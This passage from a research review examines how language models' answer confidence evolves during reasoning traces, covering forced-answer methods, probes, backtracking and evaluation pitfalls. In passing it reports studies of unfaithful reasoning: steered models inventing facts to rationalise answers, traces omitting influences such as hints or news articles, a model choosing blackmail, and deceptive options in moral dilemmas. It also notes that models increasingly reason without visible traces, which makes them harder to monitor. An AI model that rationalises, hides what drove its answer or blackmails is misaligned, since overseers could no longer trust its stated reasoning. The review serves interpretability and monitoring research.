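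Larger models settled earlier. In the R1 family, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, while the probe for the 671-billion-parameter model quickly became accurate. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so measurements taken along the written trace may miss a growing share of the reasoning.

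### Numbers, search queries and other answer formats

Answer options could make a model more likely to commit early, because it only has to recognise the right one. Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence on tasks with four different answer formats. The table shows how often the answer never changed during a trace, after they filtered out brief flips. The last column covers five models, one at two levels of reasoning effort.

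| Task | Answer format | Never changed, Qwen3-4B | Never changed, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | One of four options | 67% | 59–73% |
| Mathematics | Mostly a number | 24% | 13–38% |
| Searching documents | Free-text search query | 63% | 63–100% |
| Choosing a tool | One tool from a list | 99% | 96–100% |

The paper's main result, that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of queries, depends on this mix of tasks. Of the 3,500 examples, 500 were mathematics problems and 1,000 involved choosing a tool, a task where the answer almost never changed. Search queries are free text, but writing them may take little reasoning because they can repeat words from the question.

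Numeric answers usually changed, but often stopped changing around the middle of the trace. On mathematics, an average of 52% of Qwen3-4B's reasoning tokens came after the last change. On three harder tests, including the 2026 AIME, the figure was between 32% and 67%.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that models commit to an answer much later in written-out arithmetic. Models could sometimes give the right result straight from the prompt, but later forced answers were often wrong again. The paper defines commitment as the point from which every forced answer is right, and this usually came near the end of the trace. A single wrong forced answer therefore postpones commitment, whereas Datta and colleagues' filter ignores brief changes, so the definitions may explain part of the difference.

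Some models also have high confidence in other answers before they settle on one. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), most of gpt-oss-20b's traces on free-form mathematics problems began without a confident guess. Many moved straight to the final answer, but a good proportion first passed through one or more other high-confidence answers. These other answers almost disappeared once the model had committed. The paper suggests that the steps after commitment have no causal influence on the answer, but an answer can also stay the same because the model checked it and found no mistake.

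Training affects when a model settles on an answer, even when the answer format is the same. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared models' answers before and after reasoning on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The answer changed in 65% of cases for distilled models, which learn from the traces of a stronger reasoning model, but in only 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning and 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. In the distilled models, confidence in the final answer often jumped on the last step, so answer options alone don't make a model commit early.

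### Forecasts in free text

Models can also commit early when they have no answer options to choose from. Sarfati and colleagues gave their 32-billion-parameter forecaster an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer at once. For each question, they compared ten of these immediate answers with ten answers given after normal reasoning. The table shows how often the immediate answer matched the most common reasoned one, and how closely the average confidence stated with immediate answers agreed with the average for reasoned answers across questions.

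| Questions | Same answer | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test set | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

The small gain in accuracy from reasoning, 1.9 percentage points on the main test set, shrank further on the Al Jazeera questions.

The 67% figure may understate how much the model had settled in advance, because reasoned runs also disagree with each other. In the smaller forecaster, even at the lowest temperature, only 66% of runs gave the most common answer. Two sets of ten reasoned runs would therefore sometimes have different most common answers. The rate at which two such sets agree would be a fairer baseline than 100%.

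Inserting the model's own reasoning before the answer raised the probability of the answer that was most likely before reasoning on about two-thirds of questions. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and kept the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The other 24% presumably ended at different wrong answers. The right answer was usually missing from the immediate candidates, so the model probably lacked the necessary knowledge.

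A higher token probability doesn't necessarily mean the model became more confident in its forecast. Its stated confidence barely changed, and *The Cost of Reasoning* found that an answer's probability can rise just because the answer already appears in the reasoning trace.

The experiment used one model trained for forecasting, and its prompts included news articles, so much of the task was reading evidence rather than calculating. On Wang and Zhu's mathematics problems, answers forced at the 10% checkpoint were right about half as often as continuations. Free-text forecasts settled early, while R1's answers to multiple-choice science questions developed gradually. How early a model settles seems to depend more on how much step-by-step work the question needs than on whether it comes with options.

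### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

A model that settles on an answer before working it out may write worse reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two 32-billion-parameter models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers made the model answer several times at each of eleven checkpoints in the reasoning, and measured its confidence as the share of those answers that matched its final answer.

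They then calculated ρ, the rank correlation between confidence and position in the trace. If ρ was below 0.4, they called the trace prematurely confident. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to check the traces for flaws, such as misreading the question or drawing a conclusion that contradicted earlier steps.

| Flaws per trace | Premature confidence | Gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
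| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Wrong answers don't explain the whole difference. Among correct answers to the commonsense questions, 12.5% of prematurely confident traces had a flaw at a ρ threshold of 0.5, compared with 3.7% of the others.

But ρ depends on the order of the confidence values, not on how high they are. If confidence fluctuates around 0.4 and reaches 1 only at the last of the eleven checkpoints, ρ averages about 0.25, so the trace would usually count as prematurely confident although the model was unsure until the end. A steady rise from 0.95 to 0.99 would count as gradual, even though the model was confident from the start. Some of the flawed traces may therefore come from models that were confused, rather than committed to an early answer.

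The judge may also have made mistakes. In the paper's main example, the question is which idea James might not like. The model wrote that James would probably favour "control model" and then chose "manual". Gai and colleagues call this a contradiction, but an idea that James favours is a poor answer to the question, so it makes sense that the model rejected "control model".

Their training experiment used Countdown, a puzzle with a free-form answer. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 936 from 467, 55 and 524, which (467 + 524) − 55 solves. During training, the researchers forced answers at six evenly spaced checkpoints and subtracted a penalty from the usual training signal:

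P = η × (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

where c₁ to c₆ are the shares of forced answers that were right at each checkpoint, and η sets the strength of the penalty. If the shares are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, the bracket equals −0.81, which gives the trace a bonus. If the forced answers are right throughout, it equals zero.

On hard puzzles, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 19.1% with ordinary training to 61.1%. On easier ones, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. Among correct answers to the hard puzzles, the share with flawed traces fell from 23.5% to 9.2%.

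The gain came partly from discouraging early commitment and partly from extra information from the answer key, because a wrong trace also earned a bonus if its late forced answers were right. When Gai and colleagues applied the penalty only to correct traces, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42. That is still a large improvement, and it suggests that learning to work towards an answer in text helps on puzzles that require a search.

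### What backtracking indicates

Reasoning traces often contain remarks such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", which look like changes of mind. Boppana and colleagues used a language model to label every step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then selected the traces in which the probe gave the final answer at least 90% confidence throughout, which were 215 of the 522 traces on MMLU.

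These signs of rethinking appeared in 2.0% of steps in the confident traces and 4.5% of steps in the others. According to the paper's abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe, but at these rates a confident trace with 50 steps would contain one on average. The confident traces probably came from easier questions, which may explain part of the difference.

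The timing is even less clear. Boppana and colleagues looked for steps where the leading answer's probability shifted by at least 20%, and checked for signs of rethinking, such as "Wait", within ten steps. For R1, these signs were twice as common after a shift as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the window size and threshold, so a "Wait" is not a reliable sign that the model's answer is changing at that moment.

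Cheng and colleagues tested whether confidence affects backtracking by directly changing the activations of three 32-billion-parameter models. Each time a model proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence to get a confidence direction, which they could add to or subtract from the activations as the model wrote.

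Adding the direction at an answer proposal made the next word 22–34 percentage points less likely to start a backtrack, while subtracting it made a backtrack 36–42 points more likely. The researchers also built a second direction from the difference between proposals where the model stopped and those where it continued. It changed backtracking about as much but had little effect on stated confidence. Confidence therefore seems to be one of several things that determine whether a model stops.

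Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show how much models rely on this direction in normal use. Without intervention, the correlation between stated confidence and whether the model stopped at a proposal was only 0.15, although it could not have exceeded about 0.59 because stopping is rare. Some traces ended with a remark that the model had already spent a long time on the problem. Most traces contained only one distinct answer, so backtracking usually led the model to recheck an answer rather than replace it.

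### An agent choosing its next move

An agent makes a series of decisions, so it can settle on an action many times in one task. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a small grid where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model wrote a reasoning trace, then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers forced it to choose at many points in each trace. The model had to plan its route, but it still picked each answer from a fixed list.

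The forced choice changed six times on average before settling, and the median settling point was 49% of the way through the trace. The probability of the action the model eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when Okcu and colleagues used only the text before the model first mentioned a chosen action, so repeating a choice it had already written doesn't explain the rise. The model announced its choice in the text in 753 decisions. In all but one of these, the forced choice had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

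For 46 decisions, they also asked the model about its current situation at each point, such as whether it held the key or had a wall to its left. The forced action changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes (2.1%) coincided with one of these answers becoming correct or incorrect. The model mostly changed its mind about what to do without correcting its view of the grid. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into the wall.

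### Rationalisation, checking or habit

When a model keeps writing while its answer stays the same, the text may be a rationalisation, written to justify an answer chosen on other grounds. It may also be a check that could have changed the answer if the model had found an error, or a habit from training that has no effect on the answer. Any of these can produce a flat trajectory, so to tell them apart researchers have to change the model or its input and observe the effect.

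Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, deliberately made models rationalise. They tested five small instruction-tuned models on questions with two possible answers. A probe on the activations just before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the tasks of spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69–0.88.

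They then used the probe's direction to push the activations towards the opposite answer while the models reasoned. This often reversed their answers, and the models invented facts to support the new answers or drew conclusions that didn't follow from what they had written. In one case, a model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player.

The push continued throughout the reasoning, so it could have shaped the text and the answer separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model's own early answer normally controls its reasoning. The same method reversed few answers in a reasoning model.

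Cox and colleagues also found that an answer can still change even when a probe can predict it in advance. On the anachronism task, the probe predicted almost every answer. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of the answers changed in every model.

The written reasoning also influenced the agent in the grid. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The forced choice gave an average probability of 0.60–0.67 to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13–0.17 to the action the model had chosen for the actual prompt. In another test, they added a sentence claiming that the second-favourite action was correct. Even when the eventual action had a probability of at least 0.95, this sentence changed the forced choice in 62.5% of cases.

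These tests measured forced choices, which may overstate the lasting effect of the text. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a false claim of an error into a model's mathematics, forced answers became much worse, but 94% of continuations still reached the right answer. This is good evidence that a model can reject a false claim if it has room to continue reasoning.

Traces can also leave out things that influenced the answer. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from their 8-billion-parameter forecaster's prompts. Removing an article changed the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. When they inserted a misleading article, the forecaster adopted its claims and cited it on 81% of questions. The omissions are consistent with rationalisation, but a model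 can also use a trace to check an answer without mentioning every source that affected it.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested their warning that a flat trajectory is weak evidence of rationalisation. They added hints to their prompts and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In some distilled models, confidence in that answer rose during the reasoning whether or not the trace acknowledged the hint. Traces from QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, sometimes acknowledged the hint even though the model's confidence had been high from the start.

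Some reasoning looks like habit. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Throughout, the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to the same answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct final answers but doesn't encourage brevity.

Some of the extra text seems to be more than habit, because removing it lowered accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues added a small amount of their confidence direction from the start of each trace, responses became 8–20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4–2.3 percentage points. On the 2026 AIME, one model's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Starting after 5,000 tokens instead recovered most of the lost accuracy but shortened responses by only 3–10%. The differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them, but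 they suggest that doubt early in a trace can help the model avoid mistakes.

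## Choosing a method for a new task and checking the result

Researchers have tried all the main ways of measuring confidence along a trace on tasks with short answers, mostly mathematics problems. There is less evidence for other tasks. In the table below, "trace" means that a study measured confidence during reasoning or at successive steps of an agent's work, "start and end" means only before and after reasoning, and "finished" means only on complete answers. "Untested" means that we found no published test. The table also gives the number of generated tokens as a multiple of an 8,000-token trace, assuming 20 checkpoints, ten-token answers and, for the first two methods, 16 samples per checkpoint.

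| Method | Short free answers | Long text | Code | Forecasts | Questions of value | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | Trace | Untested | Trace | Start and end | Trace, two options | Raw trace, prefilling | 0.4 |
| Continuations | Trace | Finished | Finished | Finished | Trace | Raw trace, prefilling | 160 |
| Stated confidence | Trace | Trace | Finished | Trace | Trace, outside judge | Prefilling, or an agent that reports as it works | 0.05 |
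| Token probabilities | Trace | Finished | Trace | Start and end | Trace, two options | Token probabilities, prefilling | 0.025 |
| Probe | Trace | Finished | Finished | Trace | Start, two options | Activations, labelled examples | Almost none once trained |

Forcing answers takes more tokens when the answers are longer. If each program is 600 tokens long, forcing 16 programs at each of 20 checkpoints takes 192,000 tokens, or 24 times as many as the trace.

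Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, used single forced programs to study correctness rather than confidence. They cut stored traces from four models and had Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning off, write a program from what remained. This extra writing step can change correctness, so they compared the results with programs Qwen3-32B wrote from the full traces. Keeping only the first half of each trace made no significant difference to correctness for any model on any of the three sets of tasks.

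This doesn't show that the models had settled on a solution by halfway. On one set, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 69.5%, so removing half the reasoning could hardly have a measurable effect. On another set, of 328 real software bugs, reasoning increased the share fixed from 3.5% to 7.9%, or about 14 more bugs. A study of shortened traces therefore needs to compare them with no reasoning as well as with the full trace.

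For questions of value, one method is to make the model choose between options at every sentence of its reasoning. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) did this with moral dilemmas that each had one honest and one deceptive option, such as whether to accept praise for a teammate's work. The models stuck with the honest option for more consecutive sentences than the deceptive one.

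Macar and colleagues studied a more open decision, in which a model could blackmail someone. They ran 100 continuations from each sentence and used a language model to sort the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. This is a practical way to get an answer distribution when there is no right answer. However, they started only from traces that ended in blackmail, and that selection alone makes the probability of blackmail rise on average over the course of a trace.

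A research agent's stated confidence can refer to something other than its final answer. In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026), it refers to how well the agent's evidence supports its current intermediate conclusion. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that early confidence did not predict whether an agent would fail. One of the paper's three prompts was about a different question, whether the next step would yield useful information, but the pattern was the same with the other two.

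### A study of 200 research questions

Suppose a team has 200 research questions, such as which protein a drug blocks, and each has a known short answer. The team wants to know whether a model settles on its answer before the trace ends, and whether confidence at each checkpoint separates right answers from wrong ones.

The team uses forced answers as its main measurement and runs continuations on 40 of the questions to allow for unfinished work. It removes questions with several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of right answers grew, models became more accurate but their measured confidence fell.

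A prompt for stated confidence would have to be just as specific. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) asks the model for the probability that a partial trace will lead to a correct conclusion, but tells it to give 0% if the reasoning contains a fatal flaw. A model can correct a flaw later, so the stated probability partly reflects the quality of the text so far.

The team generates four traces per question to compare right and wrong attempts at the same question. It places one checkpoint before any reasoning and ten more at the sentence ends nearest to each tenth of the trace, much as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* does. It collects 16 forced answers at each checkpoint. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) used five, so its measured confidence could change only in steps of 0.2.

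With traces of 4,000 tokens, the costs are:

- **Traces:** 200 × 4 × 4,000 = 3.2 million tokens.
- **Forced answers:** 800 traces × 11 checkpoints × 16 answers × 10 tokens = 1.4 million tokens.
- **Continuations:** 40 traces × 5 checkpoints × 16 runs × 2,400 remaining tokens on average = 7.7 million tokens.

Generating the continuations takes the most compute, even with one trace for each of 40 questions and only five checkpoints, at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

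A pilot with 20 questions should show whether the token limit is high enough. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked a model whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where walking is wrong because the car has to get there too. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model committed to the wrong answer in 45–95% of runs with reasoning, depending on the prompt, so reasoning seemed to help. But of the 35 runs without an answer, 31 were cut off while reasoning. With a limit of 4,096, no run was cut off, and the model committed to the wrong answer in 85–100% of them.

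Next, the team pools all 704 forced answers to each question, adds any continuation answers, and groups them by meaning. To check the matcher, the team sets aside identical strings and draws 150 pairs that the matcher joined and 150 that it separated. Two people label these pairs without seeing the matcher's decisions. Suppose they find 3 wrong merges and 12 wrong splits, so the rate of wrong splits is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. If most of the wrong splits involve extra detail, such as "KRAS" and "KRAS G12C", the team has to decide how much detail an answer needs and run the matcher again.

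Hand checking matters because a standard step can fail with a particular model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, asked a model for the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly said Canberra but added different invented details, so an entailment model put them in separate clusters and the entropy was close to its maximum. Extracting the short answer before clustering solved this. They also found that attaching the question to each answer, as Kuhn and colleagues had done, made their entailment model miss matches between nearly identical answers.

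The grading of answers also needs to be checked by hand. On PopQA, Pishehvar and colleagues' program searched only the last sentence of each response for the right answer, which was often in an earlier sentence. Grading the full response raised one model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28%.

The team uses eight of the 16 samples at a checkpoint to find the leading answer and the other eight to estimate its share, which is the measure of confidence. Using separate samples avoids overstating confidence in an answer that leads by chance. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) includes a version of expected calibration error that separates the two steps this way. The team then grades the leading answer and calculates the AUROC and Brier score at each checkpoint.

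Finally, it calculates intervals by resampling questions, as Sarfati and colleagues did. A program draws 200 questions with replacement, keeps all four traces of each question drawn, and recalculates every result. It repeats this 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. Resampling single traces would make the intervals too narrow, because traces of one question tend to succeed or fail together. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.7, 800 traces give only as much information about average accuracy as

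800 / (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 258

independent ones. The same applies to how early traces settle. If 46% of traces have settled by halfway and the correlation is again 0.7, the interval is about 40–52%, whereas treating the traces as independent would give 43–49%.

### The same questions with and without options

The most direct way to test whether multiple-choice results apply to free answers is to compare trajectories on the same questions in both formats. No published study appears to have done this. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that token confidence was most informative near the end of a trace on two mathematics tests with free answers and on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but these tests differ in subject as well as format.

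The closest comparison uses finished answers. In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) gave four models questions about sound recordings, with and without answer options. The table shows averages over four question sets, and the last two rows give the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| | With options | Without options |
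|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.6% | 36.6% |
| Entropy of the first token | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Entropy over ten grouped answers | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first-token method worked better when the token was an option's letter, while grouping sampled answers worked about equally well in both formats. The best method on a multiple-choice test may therefore not be the best on free answers. The two formats didn't use exactly the same questions, because Grace and Wang shortened the free-answer version by removing questions that don't make sense without options. In one set, they removed 1,181 of the 5,000 questions.

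Answer options also supply a lot of information. When Grace and Wang removed the question and left only the recording and the options, accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that removing the options from questions about what people believe made reasoning models more accurate and made one model's reasoning more orderly. With options, models tended to look for ways to justify one of them. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) found that the effect of options on similar questions depended on the model. None of these studies measured confidence during reasoning.

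Options could change a trajectory by changing the reasoning or by changing the measurement. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that accuracy on open-ended tasks fell when models complied more fully with an instruction to give only the answer, so a forced free answer may be poor for reasons unrelated to confidence. A test could separate the two effects as follows:

1. Choose multiple-choice questions that still make sense without options, and use the text of the right option as the reference answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) converted a set of 700 general-knowledge questions in this way.
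2. Generate several traces for each question in each format.
3. At each checkpoint of a free-answer trace, force free answers in one copy. In another copy, add the options in random order and force a choice.
4. Force a choice at the same checkpoints of the multiple-choice traces.
5. Match the free answers to the options, with a separate category for answers that match none.

Comparing the two measurements from the free-answer trace shows how options affect the measurement, and comparing the forced choices from the two kinds of trace shows how options affect the reasoning. The options need to be in random order because their position can affect accuracy. On one set, one of Grace and Wang's models was right 19.7% of the time when the correct answer was the last of five options, compared with 54.5% when it was in the other positions.

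Suppose 40% of the forced free answers match the right option, 20% match a wrong one and 40% match none. The right option then accounts for 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 of the answers that match an option. Adding the options could therefore raise confidence from 0.40 to 0.67 without changing the model's preference between the listed answers. The team should compare both figures and resample by question to get an interval for each difference.

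AUROC needs a further correction, because lucky guesses limit it on multiple-choice tests. Althoubi assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If a is its accuracy and c its chance of guessing correctly, it knows a share K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

With four options and 50% accuracy, K is 0.33, and even a perfect measure of what the model knows can't exceed an AUROC of 0.83. Lucky guesses are much rarer on free answers, so the same measure could score close to 1. Guessing alone could therefore explain a lower AUROC with options.

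### Five sources of false results

Pishehvar and colleagues studied when a small model should pass a question to a larger one, which they call escalation. They sampled ten answers from the small model and used semantic entropy as the signal for escalation. Their October 2026 paper describes five ways such a signal can look better than it is. The table's figures come from synthetic arithmetic problems and GSM8K. One unit of cost is the cost of one answer from the small model.

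| Source of the false result | Promising result | What a further check showed |
|---|---|---|
| No difficulty baseline | Entropy detected wrong answers in arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs | Counting digits and operations in the question gave 0.84 and 0.83 |
| Unclear target | Entropy detected the small model's errors on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.87 | It predicted whether the large model would correct them with an AUROC of 0.73 |
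| Little room for improvement | The large model solved 66% of the arithmetic problems and the small one 39% | Always choosing the right model would solve only 68% |
| Uncounted samples | Escalating 56% of GSM8K questions gave 53% accuracy, compared with 48% for the large model alone | It cost 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 |
| Relying on one benchmark | Results on similar past questions predicted the large model's success in arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.91 | On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.52 |

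Question difficulty did not account for the GSM8K result. The number of calculations in the reference solution, used as the measure of difficulty, detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.87 for entropy. A second set of 150 questions gave nearly the same result. Using five samples instead of ten partly solved the cost problem by making escalation slightly cheaper than always using the large model. Five samples detected errors as well as ten (AUROC 0.865 and 0.862), but with three the AUROC fell to 0.79.

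Small pilots were also misleading. On 15 arithmetic problems, token confidence detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.86, but on 96 problems the AUROC was 0.43. Pishehvar and colleagues ran the 96 problems twice, and the AUROC of entropy changed by 0.037, so they treat differences below 0.04 as noise. That threshold is probably too low for some comparisons, because when they repeated the ten-sample GSM8K test on the same questions, the AUROC for predicting a useful escalation fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

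The study measured finished answers from models with 1 and 12 billion parameters, and its positive result comes from one benchmark. The same errors could easily affect trajectories, where a researcher has many more checkpoints and statistics to choose from.

### Checks for a trajectory

The first check is whether confidence improves on a baseline that predicts correctness from the question's difficulty and the length of the trace. The team can estimate difficulty from another model's success rate on each question, then test the baseline with and without confidence on questions not used for fitting. If confidence doesn't improve the prediction, it may be measuring only how hard the question is. *Playing Psychic* (2026) found that the structure of a trace was a strong predictor of correctness on coding tasks, so length alone may be too weak a baseline. For a rule that stops a model early, the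 baseline can count only the tokens written so far.

Another check removes every checkpoint after the trace first states an answer, to detect high confidence that comes from copying that answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), adding a closing line with a wrong answer to otherwise unchanged reasoning made the model give that answer in 62% of trials. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used a language model to find the first sentence that states an answer. The study ranked 12 models by how well weaker models could follow their traces, then repeated the ranking using only prefixes without an answer. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, so stated answers affected some rankings much more than others.

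Removing these checkpoints also changes the sample, because traces that state an answer early lose most of their data, so the team should report how many traces and questions remain. In the forecasting probes, a similar control left too few traces to establish a difference for one of the two models.

Regrouping the answers with a second matcher, such as a language model instead of an entailment classifier, shows whether a result depends on the grouping. The team should recalculate both the entropy and the share of traces that settled by halfway. If the conclusions differ, reading the answers that the two matchers group differently will show which matcher is wrong.

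The team checks for sampling noise by collecting a second batch of 16 forced answers at a few checkpoints in each trace. It then compares batches from the same checkpoint with batches from neighbouring checkpoints, as in the earlier split-sample check.

The last check is to test the method on a task that was not used to choose the prompt, threshold or statistic, which exposes methods that work only on the data used to tune them. *LYNX* (2025) trained a probe for early stopping on mathematics problems and used it unchanged on CommonsenseQA, where it saved up to 70% of tokens with a small gain in accuracy. CommonsenseQA is multiple choice, so this shows transfer to another subject but not to free-form answers. For the 200 research questions, a suitable held-out task would require free-form answers in a different field, and the team would fix every setting before seeing the results.
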